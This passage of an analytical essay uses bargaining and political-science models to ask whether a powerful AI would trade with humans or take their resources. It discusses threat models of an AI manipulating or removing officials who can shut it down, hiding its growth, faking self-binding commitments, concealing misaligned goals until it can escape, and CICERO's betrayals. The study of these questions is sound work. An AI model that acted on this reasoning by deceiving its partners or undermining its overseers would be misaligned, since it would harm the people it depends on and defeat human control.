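Even so, Gans argues that the AI might never try to become powerful. He assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires an AI whose goal is to gain power. Such an AI would be stronger than the one that switched it on and would take its resources, leaving the first AI with no paperclips. The first AI therefore leaves it switched off. It can safely switch on an AI that does research, because the research AI has no power either and would also lose its resources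 to any power-seeking AI it switched on. The paperclip AI still can't take anything by force, so it gets all its resources through voluntary trade.

This is a neat argument because it uses people's inability to control a powerful AI as the reason one wouldn't be built. Gans discusses two ways it could fail. One is that the first AI might give its offspring the goal of handing over whatever it seized. He doubts this would work, because the offspring could never be certain it had finished its job and might keep gathering power just in case. The other is that an AI might learn to gain power by itself while keeping its original goal. Gans says he can't settle whether that is possible, and that if it is, the AI may take everything after all.

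The first AI also seems to have easier ways around its control problem. As Gans defines it, the problem arises only if the new AI has different goals, so an AI that could copy itself faithfully could let the copy seek power. It could also gain power without creating another AI, by buying weapons or bribing guards. Thompson sets the argument aside by assuming an AI strong enough to control its subordinates. Gans presents the result as a set of conditions that would be reassuring if true, not as grounds for complacency.

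### War or compromise

Matthew Barnett, who co-wrote *Life after work*, expects restraint for a broader reason. He argues that rational parties who can communicate usually lose more and risk more by going to war than by compromising, whatever each of them values. An AI that tries to take over might fail, and then people could destroy it. Even planning a takeover is dangerous, since someone might expose the plan, and each ally the AI recruits makes exposure more likely. A very capable AI could instead get rich by selling its work.

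In Barnett's view, human weakness makes people easy to defeat but also gives AI systems little reason to defeat them, just as a billionaire has no need to rob a minimum-wage worker to protect his power. He adds that AI systems would want a stable system of property law for their own use. Because newer systems will eventually make each of them obsolete, they may not want to set a precedent for robbing the old and weak.

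To put his main argument in numbers, suppose an AI and humans are disputing resources worth 100. The AI has a 20 per cent chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 by fighting, whoever won. War is then worth 10 to the AI (20 − 10) and 70 to the humans (80 − 10), so both sides prefer any agreement that gives the AI between 10 and 30. *Agenda*, a proposal for trading with partially misaligned AIs, imagines an AI in this position proposing to take 20 per cent of everything and leave the rest to people. If the developers then revealed countermeasures that cut its chances to 5 per cent, its share would shrink.

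The same calculation gives people very little when the AI is strong. *Agenda* also describes an AI with a 99.9 per cent chance of success, which asks for 99.9 per cent of the reachable universe. If the AI would also lose 0.05 per cent by going to war, people could get at most 0.15 per cent. That share of the universe is still enormous, and *Agenda* describes such a deal as vastly better for people than losing everything. But people need a large part of the Earth now. Even at the population density of Bangladesh, 8 billion people would take up about 4 per cent of the world's land. An AI in a hurry to expand might find that land much harder to give up than a distant galaxy.

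One critic objects that an AI might earn 10¹⁸ paperclips by selling its work but ten thousand times as many by taking over the world, so it should attempt a takeover even with a one in ten chance of success. This is a good reply to the claim that a powerful AI would be satisfied with the income from its work. It doesn't show that fighting is better than every compromise, because the AI could use its chance of winning to demand a larger share.

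The two sides might not find that compromise. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the same bargaining approach and argues that the usual causes of failure are especially likely here. People find it hard to measure what AI systems can do or to see how they work, so the two sides may disagree about who would win. If the AI believes it has an 80 per cent chance of winning and the humans believe it has only 20 per cent, there may be no division that both prefer to fighting. Each side also has to trust the other to keep the agreement.

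The argument about property law has a different weakness. AI systems could respect one another's property without respecting ours. Barnett thinks they are unlikely to all unite against humans, and he may be right. But a legal system can protect some owners very well while helping them rob others, as that of the early United States did.

### How the United States bought land and took it

Carlos, Feir and Redish (2021) write in *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the US Economy* that by 1790 the federal government had concluded that buying land from Indigenous nations was cheaper than seizing it. The government had little money and no standing army, and feared the nations would side with a European power. Indigenous bows were also more accurate than the guns of the time and quicker to reload.

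In 1792 Thomas Jefferson wrote to a judge that a war over lands that a few settlers had taken would cost other Americans "a thousand times their value" in taxes. He thought it would be "more just and less expensive" to send the army against the settlers. In the terms used here, Jefferson had worked out that T was high.

Anderson and McChesney's *Raid or Trade?* (1994) turned this reasoning into a model. As The American Conservative summarises it, disputes over land turned violent when fighting became cheaper, for example because one side had better weapons, and ended in bargains when negotiating became cheaper. The historical pattern fits this model. According to Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, treaties far outnumbered battles in each decade from 1790 to 1840, but battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades. Truth on the Market's *Raid or Trade?* dates the end of the peaceful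 period to about 1830.

Reason attributes part of the change to the standing army the United States established during its war with Mexico in the 1840s. Before then, settlers who wanted land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on local militias. Afterwards, soldiers did more of the fighting and taxpayers covered the cost. T therefore depends on the cost to whoever decides to take, which can be much lower than the total cost of the war. An AI that could get a government to fight on its behalf would have a low T even if the war was ruinous for everyone else.

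Treaties are a poor measure of peaceful trade, however. Carlos and colleagues describe a spectrum from free exchange to outright theft. A 1790 law made the federal government the only lawful buyer of their land, so Indigenous nations couldn't look for a better offer. In 1823 the Supreme Court ruled that they could occupy their land but could not choose whom to sell it to. In 1830 Congress voted money to move them west of the Mississippi.

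The Cherokee cultivated their land, and a gold discovery in the early 1830s made it more valuable. They also used the American courts, and in 1832 the Supreme Court found that Georgia's laws had no force in their territory. Georgia kept up the pressure anyway. In 1835 a group of Cherokee signed a treaty agreeing to move, which the Cherokee Nation argued was invalid. The army then marched those who were still in Georgia to Oklahoma. Anyone who compares treaties with battles and counts this treaty as trade will miss that the land was stolen.

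Indigenous people kept more of their land where settlers wanted it less. In Michigan, only 651 of roughly 8,000 people ever moved west. Carlos and colleagues think this was probably because the soil and climate made the land less attractive to settlers. Elsewhere, they argue, settlers' property rights grew stronger as Indigenous property rights grew weaker. That counts against Barnett's hope that a general respect for property would protect people, since the settlers highly valued secure property rights but didn't extend them to everyone.

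The comparison with AI is loose. Settlers and Indigenous nations were all human and could form alliances and intermarry, which may have made taking harder or less attractive. But the settlers mostly wanted land, which remains after its owners have gone, while an AI that wanted people's skills would have more to lose by driving them away. The history best supports the narrower point that a buyer who pays because taking is too expensive may stop paying when taking becomes cheaper.

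### When the power to refuse makes someone a target

People's power to refuse makes it harder for an AI to take their resources, but it can also give the AI a reason to get rid of them. For example, a minister who could cut off a data centre's electricity is a danger to the AI running there, even if she never does it.

*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) treats the power to override an AI as a continuing expected loss for almost any goal the AI might have. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance each year that the minister will cut the power, and the AI would lose 500 if she did. Its average loss from her power is then 10 a year. Clark lists four ways the AI could reduce such a loss: remove her, comply with what she wants, make itself indispensable to her, or influence her. His theory doesn't predict which it will choose, because that depends on what the AI would have to give up for each.

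Suppose complying with an official would cost an AI 6 a year, influencing her advisers would cost 2 a year, and removing her would cost 50 once, or 2.5 a year over twenty years if we ignore discounting. The AI will prefer to influence her advisers. But if she hires advisers who are harder to influence, and the cost of influencing them rises to 4, removing her becomes the cheapest option. An official who resists manipulation may therefore put herself in more danger unless she also becomes harder to remove.

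The same effect can lower T for the mine's owner if she keeps the mine and sells the AI only its ore. Suppose a contract for all the ore is worth 100 to the AI, and ending her power to halt deliveries at a bad moment is worth another 20. A successful seizure would give the AI both, so with a 70 per cent chance of success, an attempt is worth 24 instead of 10. The AI would then pay at most 76 for the contract instead of 90. If she sold the whole mine, she would also give up her power to halt deliveries, and the AI would pay up to 96.

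Clark extends the argument to an AI whose goal is human welfare. Such an AI has no reason to destroy humanity, but it might have reason to manipulate or capture the few people who can override it. If it simply adds up everyone's welfare, harm to ten overseers hardly changes the total for 8 billion people. The override would be safer if a large share of the population held it, since capturing them all would then do serious harm by the AI's own measure. An AI with no concern for human welfare would not count this harm, though capturing more people would still take more resources.

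Clark's argument applies only to an AI that regards its goal as settled and sees no benefit in being corrected. An AI that was unsure of its goal, or expected to make mistakes in pursuing it, might want people to keep the power to stop it. Clark acknowledges that researchers disagree about how common settled goals will be. He also accepts that an AI may have an incentive to reduce human control that is too weak to determine what it does.

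This does not contradict Thompson's third situation, in which refusing to produce makes the AI pay in advance. An AI that kills a miner who refuses to dig still has no ore, but if it kills a minister who might cut off its electricity, it keeps the electricity, provided that her successor leaves it on. The minister would be safer if the power went off automatically whenever something happened to her, because the AI would then lose 500 for certain by removing her, instead of avoiding a 2 per cent risk of losing 500 each year.

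## Whether either side could rely on the other's promise

If the AI would lose a lot by taking the mine, that protects the owner only as long as it remains true. If she expects those losses to shrink, one year's payment is not enough. She will want the AI to promise to keep paying her even when it could take the mine and lose almost nothing.

Suppose an AI promises a supplier 40 a year for ten years. (The figures in this section's examples are invented.) In the first year, taking the goods would cost the AI 60, so paying 40 suits it. It then builds guard robots, and from the second year taking costs only 5. The promised payments add up to 400, but from the second year the AI does better to take than to pay more than 5. The supplier can therefore count on at most

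40 + 9 × 5 = 85

Even that may be too much. If she can't live on less than 10 a year, no deal is possible after the first year, and she can count on only 40.

The AI paid the supplier 40 in the first year because taking the resources would have cost it 60, and it would have paid without a contract. That payment is therefore no reason to expect the AI to keep paying for the other nine years, once it no longer depends on the supplier. The supplier can rely on the later payments only if breaking the promise would cost the AI more than 35 a year.

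### The commitment problem

In a *commitment problem*, a bargain that both sides prefer fails because one side will later gain by breaking it. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) uses this idea to explain why states sometimes fight when both would be better off with a settlement.

Fearon begins with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can convincingly promise to leave the other alone. Knowing that they will meet every day for years doesn't make their promises more convincing, because a gunslinger who is killed can't retaliate later.

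His model of shifting power is closer to the supplier's case. Suppose humans and an AI divide resources worth 100 every year, and each side values each year's gains at 90 per cent of the previous year's. The resources from this year onward are then worth 1,000 in total. The AI would have a 10 per cent chance of winning a war now, but an 80 per cent chance from next year. The winner keeps everything from then on, and war costs each side 100.

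War now is worth 800 to the humans (900 − 100) and nothing to the AI (100 − 100). Both would prefer a deal that gives the humans 90 and the AI 10 every year, which is worth 900 to the humans and 100 to the AI.

But next year a war would be worth only 100 to the humans, the same as receiving 10 a year for ever. The AI will then demand 90 a year, and the humans will give in. Even if the AI lets them have everything this year, they get 100 now and 10 a year afterwards, worth 190 in all. War now is worth 800 to them, so they attack.

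In general, the humans attack when

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the AI's chances of winning now and later, δ is the value of next year's gains relative to this year's, and c is what war costs the humans, measured in years of resources. Here the left side is 0.62 and the right side is 0.01.

A side that is losing ground can attack even when neither side has misjudged the other's strength or motives. Fearon stresses that it does so because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked. Before the First World War, for example, German leaders feared Russia's growing army. Russia might have gained by promising restraint in the Balkans, but everyone could see that it would push harder once it was stronger, so the promise was hardly worth making. Fearon doubts that this logic caused the war by itself, but he thinks it made German leaders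 more willing to risk one.

If he is right, people could have good reason to shut down a growing AI even when it offers generous terms and intends to keep them. An AI that understood this would have a reason to hide how fast it was growing.

Some concessions make the recipient's promises harder to rely on because they put it in a stronger position to demand more. In 1939 Stalin wanted a few tiny islands from Finland, and the Finns refused largely because they expected him to use the advantage to press for more. Giving an AI control of a chip factory could create the same problem. Fearon adds that war follows only under restrictive conditions, in which the two sides can't keep the balance of power steady by dividing what they trade into small enough pieces. Powell (2006) argues that the same basic mechanism operates in disputes like the Finnish one, in preventive wars and in surprise attacks.

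Fearon also describes a remedy, in which the rising side gives up some of its new strength. In the numerical example, the humans would prefer peace only if the AI limited its later chance of winning to about 12 per cent, which would leave it very little room to grow.

### Courts and payment in advance

The gunslingers lacked a sheriff. Most buyers and sellers have one, in the form of courts that make people pay for breaking contracts.

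*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) uses the example of a sale to show how a court can make promises reliable. Each party gets a payoff of 3 if both keep the bargain, and 1 if they don't trade. Without a court, a party that cheats gets 5 and the victim gets nothing, so neither risks trading. If a court makes the cheat pay damages and legal costs, cheating brings only 2, so both keep the bargain.

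A court could help the supplier in the same way. The AI saves 35 a year by breaking its promise. If the court would award her 40 a year and could collect it, by freezing the AI's bank account or sending police to its data centre, the AI does better to keep its promise. A court therefore protects her as long as the state is stronger than the AI, which may still be true long after the AI has become stronger than she is.

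This protection ends when the AI can defy the state or take it over. For the same reason, Salib and Goldstein reject a contract in which humans and AI systems promise not to destroy each other. If either side broke it, no working court would remain to hear the case, and the injured side might not survive to bring one.

If the AI paid the supplier 400 in advance, she wouldn't have to trust it to pay later or need a court to make it pay, but it would have to trust her to deliver. She would also have to hold on to the money for ten years. Once the AI can take her goods at a cost of 5, it may be able to take her savings for just as little. Thompson's case of withheld output avoids this problem by assuming that the AI can never take its payment back.

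A person trading with an AI would be safer with payment that nobody can take back, such as an operation or the published formula for a vaccine. Salib and Goldstein suggest that an AI might invent a vaccine in return for computing power. That trade would offer people this kind of safety, because the AI could not take back the formula once it was published.

Her bargaining power also limits how much she can get in advance. To make up for the payments she expects to lose, she would need 355 in the first year instead of 40. But the AI could take the first year's goods for 60, so it won't pay more than that. Even if she got the full 60, and 5 a year afterwards, she would have only 105 in total.

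### Reputation and self-binding

An AI might keep its promise because other AI systems were watching. Suppose it does business worth 1,000 a year with those systems. If cheating the supplier made them cautious enough to cut that business by 4 per cent, the AI would lose 40 a year to save the 35 it would have paid her, so it would pay.

An AI's reputation protects a human supplier only if its other trading partners find out that it cheated her and think it might also cheat them. But a merchant can be honest with other merchants and still rob people who can't do anything about it, and his partners may know him well enough not to worry. An AI that cheated could also escape the consequences by trading under a new name.

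CICERO is an AI system that plays Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and conquest, better than the average human player. Salib and Goldstein report that it does this partly by persuading people to form alliances that it later breaks. This shows how an AI can behave when it gains by breaking its word, but it is poor evidence of how an AI would treat a supplier it needed for years, because Diplomacy rewards well-timed betrayal and every game ends.

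An AI could also try to bind itself by changing its own goals. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) point out in *AGI Safety Literature Review* that an agent might want to change its goals so that it always honours contracts, because others would then be more willing to deal with it. After the change, it would keep its word even when it could gain by breaking it and no court or onlooker was there to hold it to its promise. This would be an exception, since agents generally have reason to preserve their goals: an agent whose goals change will stop pursuing the old ones.

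Whether the AI would gain by doing this depends on what would happen without a deal. Suppose the supplier's goods are worth 100 a year to the AI, and the AI needs the first year's delivery to reach a position where it would give up only 5 to take the goods.

| What the AI does | First year | Next nine years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binds itself, and she delivers | 60 | 540 | 600 |
| Doesn't bind itself, and she refuses | 0 | 0 | 0 |
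| Convinces her that it is bound when it isn't | 60 | 855 | 915 |

The AI would rather bind itself than have no deal, but it would gain more by only pretending to bind itself. An honest AI therefore needs a way to show her that the change is real. She might be able to confirm this by inspecting its code, if she could understand the code and knew that it was the code actually running. Otherwise, like the laboratory Yudkowsky and Soares describe, she couldn't tell an honest offer from a dishonest one.

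She would also want the change to apply to the AI's copies and successors. An AI that always honoured contracts could still build another AI that didn't, unless the contract ruled it out. If the AI could reach its strong position without her, it would have no reason to bind itself. It would wait a year and then take the goods, which would bring it 855. Self-binding is most promising where the AI can't grow stronger without human help, and where people ask for the binding before they help.

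### A legal order that includes AI systems

Salib and Goldstein would go beyond enforcing a single contract and let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as corporations can. They want both sides to come to value the arrangement too much to destroy it. Their argument concerns systems that could threaten humanity but couldn't be sure of winning.

Under present law, an AI belongs to the company that made it. The company would rather run a system whose goals overlap with its own by 80 per cent than one whose goals overlap by 40 per cent, so it has a strong reason to replace or retrain the second system. That system has a reason to resist, and governments would probably take the company's side. Threatening the AI with punishment adds little, because it already expects the worst. Salib and Goldstein represent the situation with these illustrative payoffs:

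| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Whatever the other side does, each does better by attacking, so both attack and get 1,000 instead of 3,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose the two sides can make enforceable contracts, and each trade is worth 3 to each of them. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could get by attacking. An attack would end the trading, so both sides prefer to continue, and they don't need a court to enforce a peace treaty. Repetition would not stop the gunslingers from shooting, because neither loses any future trade when the other dies.

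Salib and Goldstein's model ignores discounting. They say that including it would generally just mean that more trades were needed. But if each side values the next trade at 99.9 per cent of the present one, even an endless series of trades is worth only 3,000, and attacking is better. Trade is better only if the figure is above 99.94 per cent. That is less demanding than it sounds, because there might be thousands of trades a day, with little time between them.

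The eventual end of AI's dependence on people is a bigger difficulty. Salib and Goldstein note that cooperation emerges in their model only if the number of trades isn't fixed in advance. If both sides knew which trade would be the last, each would plan to attack at that point. Foreseeing this, each would rather attack one trade earlier, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier trade, back to the first. Forecasts of when AI will stop needing people differ by decades, and this uncertainty helps keep the peace. But a side that sees the end coming sooner than the other does can gain by striking first.

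Even with endless trade, the model has a second equilibrium, in which each side attacks because it expects the other to attack. Salib and Goldstein therefore also value legal rights as a signal. By granting AI systems these rights, people would show that they intended to trade and understood that they would gain from it.

Rights would also let an AI get rich and buy weapons or computing power, which could produce the shift in power that worries Fearon. Salib and Goldstein suggest that the law could withdraw an AI's rights if it used its wealth to become more dangerous. An AI with property would at least have something to lose. They think rights would reduce the danger on balance. But trade would give an AI no reason to keep the peace if human work stopped being worth buying or if the AI could win a war while losing almost nothing, and they accept that rights would do no good in those cases.

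Some evidence suggests that trade prevents violence. Research on Indian cities has found less conflict between Hindus and Muslims where the two groups had long traded with each other. In a randomised experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But these findings concern humans who were still gaining from trade, so we can learn little from them about what happens when one side no longer gains.

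### Whether the law would include humans

Barnett distinguishes two reasons an AI might do what someone wants: it might share that person's values, or it might be working for pay. For example, a paperclip-making AI could take a job and spend its wages on paperclips. He calls both cases "alignment", though some researchers would call the second AI misaligned but cooperative. He thinks the second kind is much easier to achieve and could be good enough, since most restaurant workers don't share their customers' goals either. The economist Robin Hanson has similarly argued that people should care more about whether future machines keep a shared law than whether they share human values.

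Law enforcement might stop one AI from robbing a human, but it wouldn't stop all AI systems from agreeing to rob humans together. Barnett argues that the AI systems' fear of becoming obsolete themselves could deter them, much as people might oppose confiscating the wealth of everyone over 90 because they hope to reach that age.

AI systems that fear being robbed once they become obsolete don't need a rule that also protects humans. They could protect themselves just as well with a rule against robbing obsolete AIs, since no AI will ever become a human. The fear of obsolescence also wouldn't last if AI systems learned to build successors that reliably shared their goals. Barnett doubts that anyone will ever do this perfectly, and thinks each generation will have some reason to worry about the next, but that worry supports the narrower rule as much as the one that includes humans.

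A better reason to include humans is that robbing them might hurt AI systems that do business with them. Salib and Goldstein quote a historian's account of the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the property of rich merchants of Jewish descent. After the Inquisition imprisoned these merchants, foreigners who had lent to them couldn't recover their loans and became reluctant to trade with any Portuguese merchants, including those the Inquisition hadn't targeted.

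AI systems might be able to seize human property without causing losses for AI lenders. Suppose humans own property worth 1,000 and owe AI lenders 300. The AI systems could seize everything, repay the lenders and divide the remaining 700. Business ties protect people best when their property is hard to separate from that of AI systems, for instance because many firms depend on contracts that would collapse if their human partners lost everything. Such ties can also fail, as they did in Portugal. The Inquisition's robbery damaged the country's trade, but the king and nobility could do little to stop it because the Inquisition was largely independent.

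### Why an AI might not believe us

An AI has good reason to doubt human promises too. At present, its owner can break a promise to it without penalty, take anything it earns and delete it if it objects.

Salib and Goldstein argue that giving an AI a legal right not to be deleted wouldn't reliably keep the peace. In their example, humans gain 5,000 by making an AI work for them. If the right transfers 1,500 of this to the AI, it will obey, since fighting would bring it only 1,000. The humans keep 3,500, which is more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. But if the humans gain only 3,999, they would have to give the AI at least 1,000 to stop it fighting, which leaves them with at most 2,999, so no transfer satisfies both sides.

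A human promise to uphold an AI's right is also hard to believe. Humans give up whatever the right gives the AI, so the more generous it is, the more they would gain by repealing it. If they expect the AI to become stronger, they may also want to attack it while they can. Written law helps somewhat, because judges usually follow it and legislatures are slow to change it. Salib and Goldstein prefer contract rights because people profit from trading with AIs and would lose by abolishing those rights.

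An AI may not know whether an offer is real. Its developers control much of what it reads and remembers, and they often test models in invented situations. They could show it a forged contract, and it may have no independent way to check it.

One proposal for making deals with misaligned AI systems tries to get round this problem. A developer would offer an AI payment for honest work, and people would decide whether it had earned the payment later, once they had better tools for checking its work. Until then, a foundation run by committed advocates of AI rights, with a legal duty to serve the AI's interests, would hold shares in the company for it. People would also discuss the arrangement widely online, so that a developer would find it hard to fake every trace of it in what the AI reads.

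The foundation could sue if the company broke its promise, and the company might want to keep it to make other deals later. But the shares could become worthless, or a new law could forbid the foundation to hold them. Paying the AI at once would avoid these risks, but the AI might then use the money to get around the developer's safeguards. The proposal also requires safeguards good enough that the AI would expect to be caught if it cheated, so it would not work for an AI that could easily defeat them.

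Suppose a misaligned AI thinks it has a 5 per cent chance of gaining 10,000 by hiding its goals and waiting for an opportunity to escape. Hiding is worth 500 to it. Its developers offer it 1,000 to reveal its goals, which would end its chance of escaping. If it thinks they are 40 per cent likely to pay, the offer is worth 400, and it stays silent. If it thinks they are 60 per cent likely to pay, the offer is worth 600, and it accepts.

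The developers could also raise the offer to 1,500, which would be worth 600 to the AI if it still saw a 40 per cent chance of being paid. But a larger payment gives the developers more reason to break their promise, so the AI may trust them less. Better safeguards don't have this drawback. If they cut the AI's chance of escaping to 3 per cent, hiding is worth only 300, and the AI should accept the original offer of 1,000 even though it thinks the developers will probably not pay.

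## Which people would be paid, left alone or disregarded

An AI could make a fair bargain with one supplier, honour it for years, and let her neighbours starve. If the AI doesn't value human welfare for its own sake, it has no reason to do more for people than the bargain requires. *Selective treatment* means paying or protecting some people because of what they supply, while disregarding the rest. Five questions help predict who would be paid.

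- Could the AI get the same thing from someone else, or from a machine?
- Would the AI lose anything if the person refused to supply it?
- How much would it cost the AI to take it by force or fraud?
- How long will the AI go on needing it?
- Does the person care how the AI treats other people, and would she give something up for them?

Being easy to replace lowers R, and being easy to rob lowers T. The power to refuse is easier to misjudge, because it depends on what a refusal would change, not on the asset's value. For example, an AI may badly need a hydroelectric dam, but if the dam's owner refuses to supply electricity, the turbines will keep turning unless a court or the dam's staff act on her refusal.

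How long the AI needs people affects how it treats them as well as how much it pays them in total. A clinic that costs 50 to build and saves 10 a year in lost work takes five years to pay for itself. (The figures here and below are invented.) An AI that expected to need its technicians for only three years wouldn't build one. Even an AI that expected to need technicians for ten years would gain nothing by training a five-year-old, who would be fifteen when the need ended. It would have a reason to send the child to school only if her parents insisted.

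### Investors, owners, technicians and politicians

An investor who helped to pay for a data centre may be thousands of times richer than a technician who keeps its electricity supply working, but she has already made most of her contribution and can't take it back. If the AI needs more money, another investor's will do just as well. She has only a claim on future profits left, and she depends on courts to collect it. The technician has to keep contributing every day. If he and his colleagues stay at home after a storm, the power may stay off, and the AI can't restore it by forging a document.

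The investor's position would be stronger if the AI had to raise new money every year from a small group of lenders, and the technician's would be weaker if his colleagues went to work without him.

A mine's owner may likewise be in a weaker position than the people who run it. If the engineers are willing to work for the AI, it can get the ore even if she refuses to sell, but if they refuse, her agreement isn't enough, at least until the AI finds other engineers. Owning the only deposit of its kind raises R but not T, so if the law protects her badly, the deposit's rarity mostly gives the AI more reason to rob her.

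A governing party that sells permission and protection needs other people to deliver both. When a minister orders a data centre to shut down, an official has to write to the electricity company, an engineer has to open a switch, and police may have to get past the centre's guards. If the AI controls the systems that do all of these jobs, the order has no effect. Political support is therefore worth buying only while institutions can still stop the AI. A party that accepts money to let the AI run its police gives up the power that made its permission valuable.

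The table shows how these differences might develop. The last three columns give the most the AI would pay at three stages of automation.

| Supplier | Lowest acceptable price | People needed widely | Few people needed | Nobody needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investor | 5 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Mine owner | 5 | 40 | 15 | 1 |
| Technicians | 10 | 80 | 30 | 1 |
| Governing party | 10 | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| Everyone else | Sell nothing | – | – | – |

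All four suppliers can make a deal with the AI whether it needs many people or only a few, but most would get less when it needs only a few. If each supplier split the gain evenly with the AI, the technicians' price would fall from 45 to 20 and the mine owner's from 22.5 to 10, while the investor's would stay at 7.5. Her price was low from the start because the AI could borrow from someone else, with or without robots.

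When the AI needs nobody, all the deals fail. The AI can cancel the investor's shares for nothing because no court will stop it. It still wants the ore, but it can take the mine for 1. A machine can do the technicians' work for 1, and the AI no longer needs the party's permission. The investor and the mine owner therefore lose property, while the technicians and the politicians lose their income and join the people who sell nothing.

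A second mine would hurt the first mine's owner long before then, just as a rival crew lowered the repair crew's price. If an identical mine opens while the AI still needs people widely, and the AI needs ore from only one of them, competition pushes the price towards 5, even though the AI would pay up to 40. The owners could agree not to undercut each other, but each would gain by secretly breaking the agreement. They would be safer if the AI needed ore from both mines.

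### What rulers pay their supporters

Human rulers also reward some people and neglect others, and political scientists use selectorate theory to explain whom they choose. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) defines the *selectorate* as the people with a formal say in choosing the leader, and the *winning coalition* as the smallest group whose support the leader needs to stay in power. According to the theory, leaders reward the winning coalition and keep as much as they can of what is left.

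*Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2008) presents a version of the theory in which a rival tries to win over one of the leader's supporters. Suppose the leader has 1,000 a year to spend and needs ten supporters from a pool of a thousand people. The rival could offer each of his own ten supporters as much as 100 this year. But once in power he will replace them with the people he likes best, so a supporter who joins him has only a one in a hundred chance of keeping her place.

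The leader can keep her loyal by paying her about 10 a year if she values next year's income at 90 per cent of this year's. This leaves out public services and assumes she values every extra unit of money equally. He spends about 100 in total on his ten supporters and keeps 900. If he had to choose the ten from only twenty people, she would have an even chance of keeping her place under the rival, and he would have to pay her about 18. Like the owner of one of two identical mines, a supporter gets less when many other people could take her place.

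The number of supporters also affects what everyone else gets. Suppose the leader wants his supporters to have clean water. He can give each of them a filter, which costs 2, or clean up the river for 1,000. With ten supporters, he will buy filters. With more than 500, cleaning up the river is cheaper, so people he doesn't need will get clean water too.

An AI that depends on suppliers is in a similar position. If it needs millions of people in every country, keeping the air breathable and the hospitals open for everyone may take fewer resources than looking after its suppliers separately. If it needs only a few thousand, it can house them somewhere with filtered air instead of keeping the air breathable for everyone.

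The comparison fails in two ways. First, rulers in the theory pay supporters who could help a rival take power, but suppliers have no rival to help if there is only one powerful AI. Suppliers can still refuse to work, but that is a weaker threat if the AI can wait. Second, an AI might eventually need no people at all, while a human ruler always needs some, such as guards.

The evidence for the theory is disputed too. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, challenge an earlier book's claim that most of democracy's effects come from the size of the winning coalition. They argue that the book's statistical method suffers from omitted variable bias, so something the analysis left out may explain those effects.

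### The resource curse

Another reason for leaders to provide public services is that healthy, educated people produce more and therefore pay more tax. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's model, this reason matters less to a government with "free resources", meaning income that requires little work from its citizens. Their main examples are oil and foreign aid.

They tested this with data from 108 countries between 1972 and 1994. They measured the public goods that help people to organise, using civil liberties, the number of radios, the number of general strikes, and whether the government reported its tax revenue. They then looked at countries where protests, riots and similar events had become more common over five years. In those with the smallest winning coalitions, extra oil or aid income worth 10 per cent of the economy was associated with a fall of about a fifth of a standard deviation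 in these goods five years later. In those with large coalitions, it made no significant difference. The effect is modest, and they acknowledge that their measure of revolutionary threat is primitive.

This is one version of the *resource curse*, the idea that natural wealth can harm the country that has it. A government that lives mainly on such wealth, usually by selling oil to foreigners, is called a rentier state. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2013) reviews the research and reports that oil helps authoritarian governments to survive. It cites an analysis combining 246 estimates from 29 studies, which found that oil had a robust negative effect on democracy. No country with a high income from oil and gas had successfully become democratic between 1960 and the review.

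However, Ross reports that researchers don't agree on why this happens, and that most other minerals don't seem to have the same effects. This complicates applying the resource curse to AI, because if rulers neglected people simply because they had another source of income, copper should have the same effects as oil. He does warn that researchers have studied other minerals much less closely than oil.

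Smith and Waldner are more sceptical. In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, they argue that the political curse is overwhelmingly confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that oil may have helped new democracies elsewhere to survive. Latin America's oil producers, for instance, have become democratic since the early 1980s.

Even rulers who could neglect their people don't always do so. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both were very poor in the 1970s, and each kept the same autocrat from then on. Oman rapidly expanded its public services, and child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's small circle kept the money, infant deaths fell only from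 263 to 109.

Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by the threats that rulers faced. Rulers with oil prefer to pay a small group and keep the rest of the money, but they build welfare states when they fear a revolt. Ordinary Omanis could therefore offer not to rebel in return for welfare, even though their government didn't need their taxes.

### When AI is the oil

The Intelligence Curse, a series of online essays, applies this reasoning to AI. It argues that powerful organisations look after people because those people make them money or could threaten their power. If AI does all the work, governments will get their revenue from taxes on AI companies and have no economic reason to pay for schools or hospitals. According to the essays, the effect will be stronger than that of oil, because oil runs out and oil states still need human soldiers and officials.

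The Intelligence Curse suggests watching where governments get their money. In 2022, taxes on companies provided 11.5 per cent of the average government's revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. This warning sign is clearly imperfect, because Norwegians have done extremely well. The paper attributes their success to Norway having been a stable democracy with a capable civil service before it found oil, and concludes that democracy is probably necessary to escape the curse. It doubts that people could rely on the threat of revolt, as in Oman, because a government with advanced AI could detect plots early and use drones against an uprising.

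*Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on the output of AI systems, argues that governments should introduce the tax before they lose their reasons to care about citizens. It overstates the precedent when it claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with Oman's child mortality rate. Its argument about timing is stronger, because voters can more easily demand a share while the government still needs them.

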